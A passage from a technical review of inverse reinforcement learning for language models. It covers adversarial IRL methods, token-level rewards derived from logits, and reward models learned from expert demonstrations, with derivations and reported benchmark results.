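$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{experts}}\bigl[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi}\bigl[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)\bigr]$$

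Each step raises the reward of expert texts and lowers the reward of texts to which the current model assigns high probability. Suppose training on the toy task starts with a reward of zero for every text and takes one step of size 1.

| Text | Experts | Model before | Change in reward | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 60% | 25% | +0.35 | 34.5% |
| ba | 30% | 25% | +0.05 | 25.6% |
| aa | 10% | 25% | −0.15 | 20.9% |
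| bb | never | 25% | −0.25 | 18.9% |

The changes shrink to zero as the model's probabilities approach the experts'.

The generator, with distribution $q$, then trains to maximise its average reward plus its entropy $H(q)$. This sum equals $\log Z-\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_\phi]$, so it is highest when $q$ is exactly $p_\phi$. If developers froze the fitted reward in the toy task, a perfect imitator would score 0 and a generator that always writes "ab" would score −0.51. By contrast, freezing the discriminator made writing "ab" every time the best strategy.

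But likelihood training has the same goal. If the reward model can represent any reward and training is perfect, the two methods end with the same generator. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved a general version of this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showing that if the reward is unrestricted, reinforcement learning on the reward found by IRL exactly reproduces the expert's behaviour. They point out that with a finite sample, the program would never do anything that the sample doesn't contain. Any advantage of IRL over likelihood training has to come from restrictions on the reward, or from differences in how the two methods fail when the generator can't match the experts.

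### The link to GANs, and two algorithms from robotics

The sum $Z$ runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for real sentences. One remedy is to estimate it from texts that the generator writes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that an IRL algorithm of this kind is equivalent to a GAN with a particular discriminator,

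$$D_\phi(y)=\frac{p_\phi(y)}{p_\phi(y)+q(y)}$$

This has the form of the ideal discriminator, but the generator's probability $q(y)$ is a known number and only $p_\phi$ has to be learned. For a language model, computing $q(y)$ means multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. If the generator's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, it works out as

$$\log D_\phi(y)-\log\bigl(1-D_\phi(y)\bigr)=R_\phi(y)-\log q(y)-\log Z$$

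The average of $-\log q(y)$ over the generator's texts is the generator's entropy, so the entropy bonus follows from the algebra. Finn and colleagues noted that SeqGAN's discriminator did not use the generator's probabilities, although they were available. They expected their version to be more stable because its ideal $R_\phi$ stays the same when the generator changes.

Their paper is theoretical. When Fu and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots, it learned very poorly, which they attributed to noise in estimates based on whole sequences of actions. Two algorithms avoid this problem by scoring one action at a time.

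The first is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon, from which TextGAIL takes its name. Its discriminator receives a state and an action, and its output can take any form. Training brings the program's occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, closer to the expert's. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two measures, minus a multiple of the entropy. In text generation, the state contains everything written so far, so matching these frequencies is the same as matching the distribution of whole texts. But GAIL doesn't produce a reusable reward because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything if training succeeds.

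Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), their own algorithm, puts the generator's probability back into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. Without this division, the best $f$ is the log-probability of the expert's action, as in the spread-out reward for the toy task. For text, a likelihood-trained model already provides this. The division is useful when a robot trained in one environment has to work in another, because a shaped reward can then lead to the wrong behaviour. In the robot experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL at plain imitation and much better after the environment changed.

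Text generation probably does not benefit in the same way. Its environment never changes, since every action appends a token. The proof that $g$ recovers the true reward also assumes that a function of the current state can be separated from a function of the next state. This assumption fails in text generation because the next state contains the current one.

### A reward for every word

Shi and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to text in 2018. They criticized earlier adversarial methods for giving a reward only at the end of a text and for mode collapse in the generators. Their reward model is a small neural network that scores each word based on the text before it. The total reward $R_\phi$ is the sum of these scores $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$.

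To estimate the second half of the gradient, they use importance sampling. The generator writes a batch of texts, and each text $y_j$ counts in proportion to

$$w_j\propto\frac{\exp\bigl(R_\phi(y_j)\bigr)}{q(y_j)}$$

The weights correct for the difference between how often the generator produces a text and how likely that text is under the reward model. In the toy task, with the fitted reward and the untrained generator, "ab" has six times the weight of "aa", and "bb" has zero weight.

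Training starts with a generator pretrained by maximum likelihood, then alternates between updating the reward model and the generator. The generator maximises its reward plus its entropy. Results were best with ten reward updates for every generator update, which agrees with the finding in SeqGAN that the discriminator must keep pace with the generator. Likelihood pretraining worked best with 50 passes over the data for 20-token texts and 10 passes for 40-token texts.

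Rollouts are still needed even when every word has a reward, because a word's value also includes the rewards for later words. Shi and colleagues estimate those later rewards by sampling continuations, while the word's own reward is available without sampling.

On SeqGAN's synthetic test, the method had an oracle loss of 6.913, against 7.038 for LeakGAN. With 40 tokens, the losses were 7.083 and 7.197. The oracle's own sequences scored 5.750 at the shorter length and 4.071 at 40 tokens, so the method's loss was still far above the oracle's on the longer texts. Its margins over LeakGAN mean little, since lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained generator reduces the oracle loss much further.

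The test on image captions is more informative because it measures variety as well as quality. Shi and colleagues trained their generator on 80,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Forward BLEU measures quality by comparing generated captions with held-out human ones. Backward BLEU measures variety by comparing the human captions with generated ones, so it falls if the generator omits kinds of captions that people write.

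| Source of the captions | Forward BLEU-4 | Backward BLEU-4 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.523 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 0.615 |
| IRL | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.622 |

Measured by BLEU, LeakGAN's captions resemble human captions more than other human captions do. Shi and colleagues suggest that LeakGAN reuses a few safe patterns, and its lower backward score, which measures variety, supports this. The IRL generator scores close to real captions on both similarity and variety. Its variety score is slightly higher than theirs, which shows that BLEU is a rough measure.

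Twenty people judged whether each of 20 sentences per method was real. They judged 55.0% of IRL's captions to be real, compared with 54.3% for LeakGAN, 45.0% for SeqGAN and 72.5% for real captions. With so few sentences, IRL and LeakGAN are effectively tied. On film reviews, which have longer and more complex sentences, IRL had a clearer lead over LeakGAN, with 46.3% against 38.5%, while real sentences scored 69.8%.

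### Does IRL prevent mode collapse?

Shi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the greater variety. They argue that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GANs minimise, contains $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}]$. This term severely penalises a generator for writing anything that doesn't occur in the training data, so the generator produces safe texts. IRL instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_\phi]$, where $p_\phi$ is never zero because it is an exponential.

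The argument has two flaws. First, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is never zero for a text that the generator writes, so GANs don't have the problem that IRL is supposed to solve. Second, $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_\phi]$ still penalises unlikely texts more than missing ones, even if $p_\phi$ is never zero. Suppose the learned reward in the toy task gives "bb" a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest in the experts' proportions. If a generator otherwise keeps these proportions, its divergence is 0.11 when it never writes "aa" and 0.37 when it writes "bb" a tenth of the time.

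Finn and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. They expected that a generator too simple to match the experts would concentrate on what it can do well, as the student did in Chi and colleagues' later simulation. Its texts would then be more realistic but less diverse than those from likelihood training.

The entropy bonus is a better explanation for the variety that Shi and colleagues measured. With the bonus, a generator that can reproduce the experts' full range of text gets the best score by doing so, whereas SeqGAN's reward has no such term. Shi and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test their method without the bonus. Caccia and colleagues' GAN also had an entropy bonus and still performed worse than likelihood training, so the bonus alone isn't enough to outperform it.

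### Learning the weights of known qualities

In *How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?*, Ghosh, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to write a short description of a person or animal from a table of facts. They defined five measures of quality by hand and used IRL to learn only their weights, a much smaller task than training a reward model that scores every word and has to learn from scratch what good writing is. The measures are the share of facts mentioned, how well a question-answering model can recover the facts from the description, the absence of repetition, fluency according to GPT-2, and BLEU. The gradient for each weight is the measure's average over expert descriptions minus its weighted average over generated ones.

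They used 4,623 tables from Wikipedia, 80% of them for training. The score is the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 30.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights (best version) | 34.17 |
| IRL, learned weights (best version) | 34.38 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the hand-made measures, and learning the weights adds almost nothing. The weights also did not converge. An expert description matches itself perfectly, so its BLEU score is always far above that of a generated one, and training keeps raising the weight of BLEU. With three measures, BLEU received 72% of the weight. Ghosh and colleagues reduced this to 45% by scaling down the experts' BLEU scores, but then the method no longer optimises a fixed objective. They also had to mix in likelihood training to keep the generator stable.

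They then tested whether learned weights carry over to new subjects by training on one category of people and testing on another. They used only measures that don't require a reference text. For each training category, they report the test category where IRL and equal weights differed most. IRL won by 2.5 points when trained on politics and tested on sports, and by 2.6 from law to academia, but lost by 2.2 from sports to academia. Tables about athletes contain unusual facts, and the learned weights may have fitted those too closely.

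In *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) had more success using the same idea to generate programs. Human raters preferred these programs to those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### R-AIRL: rewards from expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the approach to models that reason before answering. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a language model as a critic that estimates the probability that each token belongs to good reasoning. The token's reward is the log-odds of that probability.

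The critic learns to separate good solutions from bad ones, because learning only to separate expert texts from generated ones would lead it to reward the experts' style. A generated solution counts as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and bad otherwise. The bad examples also include expert solutions with errors added, such as a changed number or a plus turned into a minus.

The critic can score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, difficult exam questions from many subjects, and medical exam questions.

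| Training method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Verifier | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

Across three models and three datasets, the sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The gains were 14 to 16 points on GSM8K and mostly within the margin of error elsewhere. Training with a verifier was better in all nine.

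The collapse to 38.4% shows how unstable the dense reward can be. Fanconi and colleagues explain that scoring every token gives the critic more chances to be wrong, and its mistakes add noise to the reward. Generators also benefit little from the dense reward, because R-AIRL trains with GRPO and averages the token rewards over each solution, giving every token in a solution the same score.

The learned reward is more consistently useful for choosing between finished answers. When the generator wrote 16 solutions and the critic picked the one with the highest average reward, accuracy was higher than with a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, in the case where dense training had failed, but accuracy there still reached only 55.7%. Critics trained on another dataset or from another model also helped in all 18 combinations tested. With many samples, majority voting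 became competitive, and votes weighted by reward worked best.

To test whether the reward can locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues put one mistake into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best result they highlight, which used the interval reward, the drop was within seven tokens of the mistake 86.1% of the time. Chance would give about 56% because the intervals are so wide. The dense reward gives stronger evidence. For the same model, the drop was within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. But the mistakes were changed numbers and operators, the same kinds that the critic had seen in training. Reasoning errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to find, and the paper offers only individual examples for those.

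R-AIRL needs expert solutions whose final answers a program can compare, though it needs no separate verifier. Much of its success comes from this comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% when the critic learned only to tell expert solutions from generated ones and 56% when it also used agreement between answers. Adding errors to the expert solutions barely changed accuracy after training, but the gain from choosing among 16 solutions rose from 8 points to as much as 18. Developers could not use the comparison on a task without short answers, such as writing a letter.

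### rePIRL: an IRL reward alongside a verifier

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the maximum-entropy gradient, with importance weights like those of Shi and colleagues. Wu, Zhu and colleagues collected four expert solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. They trained the generator with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

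| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics (average of five tests) | Coding (average of two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Verifier alone | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then verifier | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 41.6% | 39.8% |

Fine-tuning on the expert solutions made the model worse, but the same solutions were useful as a source of rewards. The mathematics averages are not very reliable, because they give AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH-500's 500. For Qwen2.5-3B, rePIRL led the verifier alone by 1.8 points, and 1.3 points of that lead came from two AIME problems. The leads in coding were larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points for the two models.

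Wu and colleagues say rePIRL makes minimal assumptions about the expert, since it doesn't require the expert's probabilities or labels for individual steps. But its main version requires a verifier, which it uses in two ways. The verifier's score makes up most of the generator's reward, and the learned reward has 5% or 10% of the weight. The verifier also sorts the reward model's training data, so that the generator's correct solutions count as expert solutions and only its failed ones count as non-expert. Without this sorting, the smaller model's average mathematics score fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as with the verifier alone.

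The learned reward can also work without the verifier's score. Training the smaller model on the learned reward alone improved its result on MATH-500 by 13.6%. In another test, Wu and colleagues froze a finished reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on other mathematics problems. The new model did about as well as one trained with a verifier, although they had to add a reward for correct formatting to discourage exploitation of the learned reward. On problems the model could not solve at first, the learned reward led to early progress, while the verifier's score stayed near zero and was of little use for training. Selecting answers with the frozen reward model also gave better results on AIME than majority voting.

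The importance weights become less reliable as solutions get longer. Each weight divides by the probability of the whole text, which is a product of token probabilities, so small errors multiply. If every token probability is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 20-token sentence is wrong by a factor of 1.2, and that of a 1,000-token solution by a factor of about 21,000. A few solutions can then dominate the estimate. In the experiments, using the weights still worked better than replacing them with extra generator updates. However, the solutions were at most 3,000 tokens long, much shorter than what reasoning models now write on hard problems.

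## Token rewards already contained in a likelihood-trained model

A generator trained by maximum likelihood already gives every token a score, so the second model that R-AIRL and rePIRL each train to supply rewards may be unnecessary. In the toy task, the log-probability of each expert letter was one of the rewards that fitted the experts' texts, and a likelihood-trained generator can compute it in a single pass. Since 2022, several groups have used such scores to obtain token-level rewards without a discriminator or rollouts.

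### From logits to rewards

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. The link between logits and rewards comes from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the kind used in maximum-entropy IRL. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total of future reward and entropy that a generator can expect after the text $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the next token is $a$. These soft values obey the soft Bellman equation,

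$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added and $V$ is zero for a finished text. The best generator then chooses $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. A language model converts its logits $f$ into probabilities by the same formula, so we can treat the logits as soft Q-values. Reinforcement learning normally starts from the reward and works out $Q$. Here $Q$ is known, and solving for the reward gives

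$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

The two $V$ terms are potential-based shaping, so a text's total reward is its log-probability plus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer.

If training on the toy task ends with logits equal to the log-probabilities, $V$ is zero everywhere. A first "a" then has a reward of −0.357 and a "b" after it has a reward of −0.154, which add up to −0.511, or log 0.6. But training could equally have ended with both logits after "a" higher by 2, because adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities.

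| Logits after "a" | Reward for "a" | Reward for "b" after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b: −0.154, a: −1.946 | −0.357 | −0.154 | −0.511 |
| b: 1.846, a: 0.054 | −2.357 | 1.846 | −0.511 |

Likelihood training determines the total but not $V$. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that choosing the reward with the smallest norm makes it unique, but expert texts give no reason to prefer that reward.

The derivation also shows a limit on what reinforcement learning can do with such a reward. With a full entropy bonus, the best generator is the model the reward came from, so training changes nothing. Without the bonus, the best generator always writes the single most probable text, which is "ab" in the toy task. A smaller bonus gives a generator between these two, much like lowering the original model's temperature.

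### Rewards from teacher forcing

Teacher forcing is another name for training a model on the true previous tokens, as maximum-likelihood training does. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, proved that it optimises the same objective as IRL if experts choose tokens with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q$. To recover the reward, they used the ordinary Bellman equation, which has a maximum where the soft version has the logarithm of a sum:

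$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-\max_{a'}f(s',a')$$

When this reward is added up over a text, each token lowers the total by the gap between its logit and the highest logit at that position. The text with the highest total is therefore the one the old generator writes when it always picks its most likely token.

They fine-tuned T5-Base on 60,000 exchanges from DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations. They then froze this model, used its logits as the reward, and trained a copy with REINFORCE to reply to a million lines of film dialogue, without using the films' own replies.

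| Training after fine-tuning | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Copying its own replies to the film lines | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward from a model that predicts BLEU | 10.34 | 4.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward from the logits | 11.02 | 4.30 |

The gain was smaller on question paraphrasing, with 124,000 training pairs. The score, BLEU with a penalty for copying the input, rose from 23.27 to 23.78.

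Giving the whole reward at the end of the reply instead of token by token lowered BLEU-2 from 11.02 to 9.75. The total reward was the same, so the token rewards must have helped by making the updates less noisy. The generator still soon wrote meaningless sentences when it learned from replies sampled from its latest version, so Hao and colleagues updated the copy used for sampling only once every 5,000 steps.

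The film lines were new inputs, so these gains don't show that a model can improve using only its original demonstrations. The theory doesn't explain the gains either, because if the best possible result is the old generator's most likely reply, copying that generator's own replies should have worked nearly as well. Hao and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider range of replies the generator tries during reinforcement learning.

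### Inverse soft Q-learning

Instead of recovering the reward after likelihood training, inverse soft Q-learning shapes it during training. Garg and colleagues proposed the method, also called IQ-Learn, in 2021. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote it as likelihood training with one extra term. Apart from scaling, the generator minimises

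$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\Bigl[\lambda\bigl(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\bigr)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Bigr]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Without a discount, the expression being squared is the token reward derived above. The extra term, a temporal-difference term because it compares values at successive positions, keeps the rewards of expert tokens close to zero. It also ties down $V$, which likelihood training leaves free. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives back ordinary likelihood training.

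The method needs only expert texts, so it doesn't have to sample new ones during training. For T5-Base, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for likelihood training. Sampling a batch of new texts would have added another 443 milliseconds. For the largest T5 model, with 3 billion parameters, an update took about 30% longer than with likelihood training.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the methods on summarising news, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and, with the PaLM 2 model, on summarising Reddit posts and translating from English to German. Task performance improved slightly, and the outputs were more varied at a given level of performance. On translation, BLEU rose from 32.3 with likelihood training to between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on $\lambda$. Gains were larger on small datasets. On the smallest subsets of the news data, likelihood training overfitted and its results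 worsened as training continued, but this did not happen with inverse soft Q-learning. An entropy bonus alone could not prevent the overfitting.

They also tested the rewards by having the models write answers to the validation prompts, adding up the token rewards in each answer, and measuring the rank correlation between this total and a standard quality score. The training data for the inverse soft Q-learning models in this test also included some generated texts.

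| Task and quality score | Inverse soft Q-learning | Likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

This is the most direct evidence against taking rewards from an ordinary likelihood-trained model, since its rewards are almost uncorrelated with quality. But the correlations were computed across answers to different prompts. The total reward includes the value of the prompt, which likelihood training does not constrain. Variation in that value could hide a real ability to rank answers to the same prompt, which is all that reinforcement learning needs.

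### Progress during fine-tuning as a reward

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) start from the same equivalence, proving that supervised fine-tuning is inverse soft Q-learning with no discount and no penalty on the rewards ($\lambda = 0$). They drop the unreliable $V$ terms and begin with the log-probability of each token.

That reward has an obvious flaw. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer of 10 tokens scores −6.9 and one of 20 tokens −13.9, and the generator learns to stop early. To correct this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a reference model, a copy of the generator saved halfway through fine-tuning:

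$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. The sum of a text's token rewards is the raw score that an ideal discriminator would give the text when distinguishing the finished model's texts from the half-trained model's.

Unlike shaping, this subtraction changes which texts are best. Suppose that halfway through training in the toy task, the generator's probabilities are midway between the untrained generator's and the experts'. The last column shows the best generator for the new reward if a penalty of weight 1 keeps it close to the fine-tuned model.

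| Text | Halfway | Fine-tuned | Reward | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 42.5% | 60% | +0.34 | 69% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30% | +0.09 | 27% |
| aa | 17.5% | 10% | −0.56 | 5% |
| bb | 12.5% | never | −∞ | never |

Reinforcement learning continues roughly in the direction of fine-tuning and overshoots the experts. This is harmful if the aim is to match them, but it can help if fine-tuning had only partly removed the model's bad habits.

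Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a public dataset whose answers come largely from stronger language models. They then ran REINFORCE on the same prompts, crediting each token with its own reward and those of all later tokens. They call this Dense-Path REINFORCE. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

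| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | Arena-Hard without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 48.1% |

On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the gains over fine-tuning were between 0.22 and 0.46 points. Without the subtraction, the models did worse than after fine-tuning on 15 of 16 measures. A reference model from about halfway through training worked best. An earlier one was too weak to be a useful comparison, and with a later one the two models were so similar that the reward nearly vanished.

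Putting the $V$ terms back into the reward lowered the win rates by 2 to 9 points, although in theory it should make no difference. Giving the whole reward at the end lowered Llama's win rates by about 2 points and Mistral's by 11 to 14. On average, token rewards and a single final reward push the generator in the same direction, so the advantage of token rewards is less noise, as in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

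The rewards can sometimes locate an error. In a single example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution to a problem about overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the changed digit. They also prove that errors in the reward stay small when the generator is close to the experts, but the proof assumes a strong penalty on large rewards, while their equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty.

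### A general reward model in every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its reward endogenous and compute it from the model's logits with the soft Bellman equation, without further training.

On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses and guessing would give 50%, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models trained for the purpose scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model to judge the responses gave at most 64.6%. The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. The test used an instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't show that pretraining alone produces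 such a reward.

A prompt can change what the reward favours. The model agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time when told to prefer academic answers, and 30.4% when told to prefer entertainment.

For reinforcement learning, Li, Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as both the generator and the frozen reward model. After training on competition problems, the generator's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. More than a third of the combined gain came from one test, Minerva, where accuracy rose from 12.1% to 22.8%. In the example they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Much of the gain could therefore come from suppressing unlikely continuations. They don't report a comparison with the original model sampled at a lower temperature, which would have been useful.

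They argue theoretically that reinforcement learning repairs the accumulation of errors. They prove that the likelihood-trained model falls short of the experts by at most the order of $H^2\varepsilon$, and the model trained on its own reward by at most the order of $H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the text and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. Both are upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is smaller. Exact likelihood training also need not get worse with length, though Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that nobody seems to have studied the effect of imperfect optimisation.

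A bigger problem is how the theorem measures quality. It assumes that the experts maximise reward plus entropy, but it compares generators by reward alone. Under that assumption, a text's true reward is its log-probability under the experts plus a constant, so a generator's average reward is the negative of the oracle loss, up to a constant. Both measures would therefore rank a generator that always writes "ab" above the experts.

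Li, Xu and colleagues also show that the procedure works only once. The new generator is already the best one for its reward, so extracting a reward from it and training again would change nothing.

### What can reinforcement learning add?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question how training on a reward could help if the reward comes from the same demonstrations and the same model. By the data processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about the experts than its training data, and texts sampled from the generator add none. They prove that if the reward is the sum of a generator's token log-probabilities, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus reaches the same solution as likelihood training. Their proof is for preference data, but they note that the argument also applies to demonstrations.

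They prove a similar result for SPIN, a method that trains a generator to favour expert answers over its own. In a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The ordinary version isn't linear, and in Li, Vu and colleagues' tests its answers beat those of the fine-tuned models 51% to 59% of the time.

One reply to the objection is that reinforcement learning trains the generator on its own unfinished texts, which likelihood training does not. Hao and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues both rely on this argument. But the reward for those texts comes from a model that wasn't trained on them either. Training on its own attempts also helps a program most when it can undo a mistake, and a generator can't delete a token. In a small maze tested by Wulfmeier and colleagues, such training raised the success rate by more than 11% when the program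 could return to its path after a wrong move, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't. When they added generated texts to the training of T5-Base on GSM8K, variety improved considerably but accuracy hardly changed.

The choice of reference model is a better answer. The information in Li, Vu and colleagues' reward was already available, but likelihood training doesn't use the difference between two stages of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on that difference optimises a different objective, so it can produce a different model without any new information. The result also held at several sampling temperatures on LIMA, so it doesn't depend on one favourable temperature. Swamy and colleagues saw something similar with DPO, which trains a generator directly on preference pairs. DPO's implied reward also compares the trained model with a reference model, and using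 that reward to choose among the generator's own answers improved the results, though a separately trained reward model was clearly better at choosing.

To find out why a separate reward model helps, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one model by DPO on human preferences, and trained a reward model on the same data from the same starting point. They then generated 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. This beat DPO on the human data alone, even though the reward model was trained only on that data.

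They then tested explanations one at a time. All versions stayed close to their starting model in the same way, so better regularisation could not explain the difference. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make learning easier. The gain also remained when all the training summaries came from one model, so it did not depend on the reward model having seen more varied data.

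They favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators that do well by a simple standard. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the generator chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the generator.

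This explanation doesn't justify rewards taken from the generator itself, which are as complicated as the generator because they consist of its own probabilities. When Swamy and colleagues restricted a reward model to that form, it became less accurate on held-out preferences, and adding DPO's reference model reduced its accuracy further. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests a possible cause. In its analysis, how training on one answer changes the reward of another depends partly on whether the two share tokens, so this kind of reward can respond to wording rather than quality.

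## Large language models as judges trained on expert answers

Swamy and colleagues suspect that recognising a good text is simpler than writing one. If so, the reward should come from a model other than the generator. In TextGAIL, that model needed pretraining before it could judge stories at all. Since 2024, several groups have used large language models both as the generator and as the judge, which is the discriminator that scores the generator's answers.

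Pretraining removes two of SeqGAN's problems. The judge doesn't have to learn the language from the expert texts, and developers can describe the task to it in a prompt. The generator writes fluently from the start, so the judge can't reject its texts for bad grammar alone. But large language models also detect a writer's habits, such as a fondness for certain verbs or a typical length, and a judge can use these to tell two sources apart almost perfectly without learning anything about quality.

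### A classifier trained once

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, considered adversarial training too unstable and computationally demanding for large models, so they trained a classifier once, froze it, and used its log-odds as the reward. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to prompts from a public dataset for training assistants, with about 25,600 answers for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task. The generators were small models, GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, fine-tuned on these answers.

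They used the classifier for best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N answers and a program returns the one the classifier scores highest. This requires the classifier only to rank the answers correctly, as Sun and van der Schaar point out in their later survey. The generator can't learn to exploit the classifier, because it never trains on the scores.

The classifier needs positive and negative examples, and the obvious choice is to use the demonstrations as positives and the generator's own answers as negatives. Three options were compared.

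| Classifier | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | Generator before fine-tuning |
| SFT-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | Generator after fine-tuning |
| Init-SFT | Generator after fine-tuning | Generator before fine-tuning |

With Init-Demo, the classifier can score well by recognising GPT-4's wording and layout. SFT-Demo makes this worse because fine-tuning has already brought the generator closer to GPT-4 in quality, so more of the remaining difference is stylistic. In the toy task, this classifier would have nothing to learn if the generator were perfectly fine-tuned. With Init-SFT, both sets of answers come from the same model and share its style, so the classifier, which is never shown a demonstration, has to learn what fine-tuning changed.

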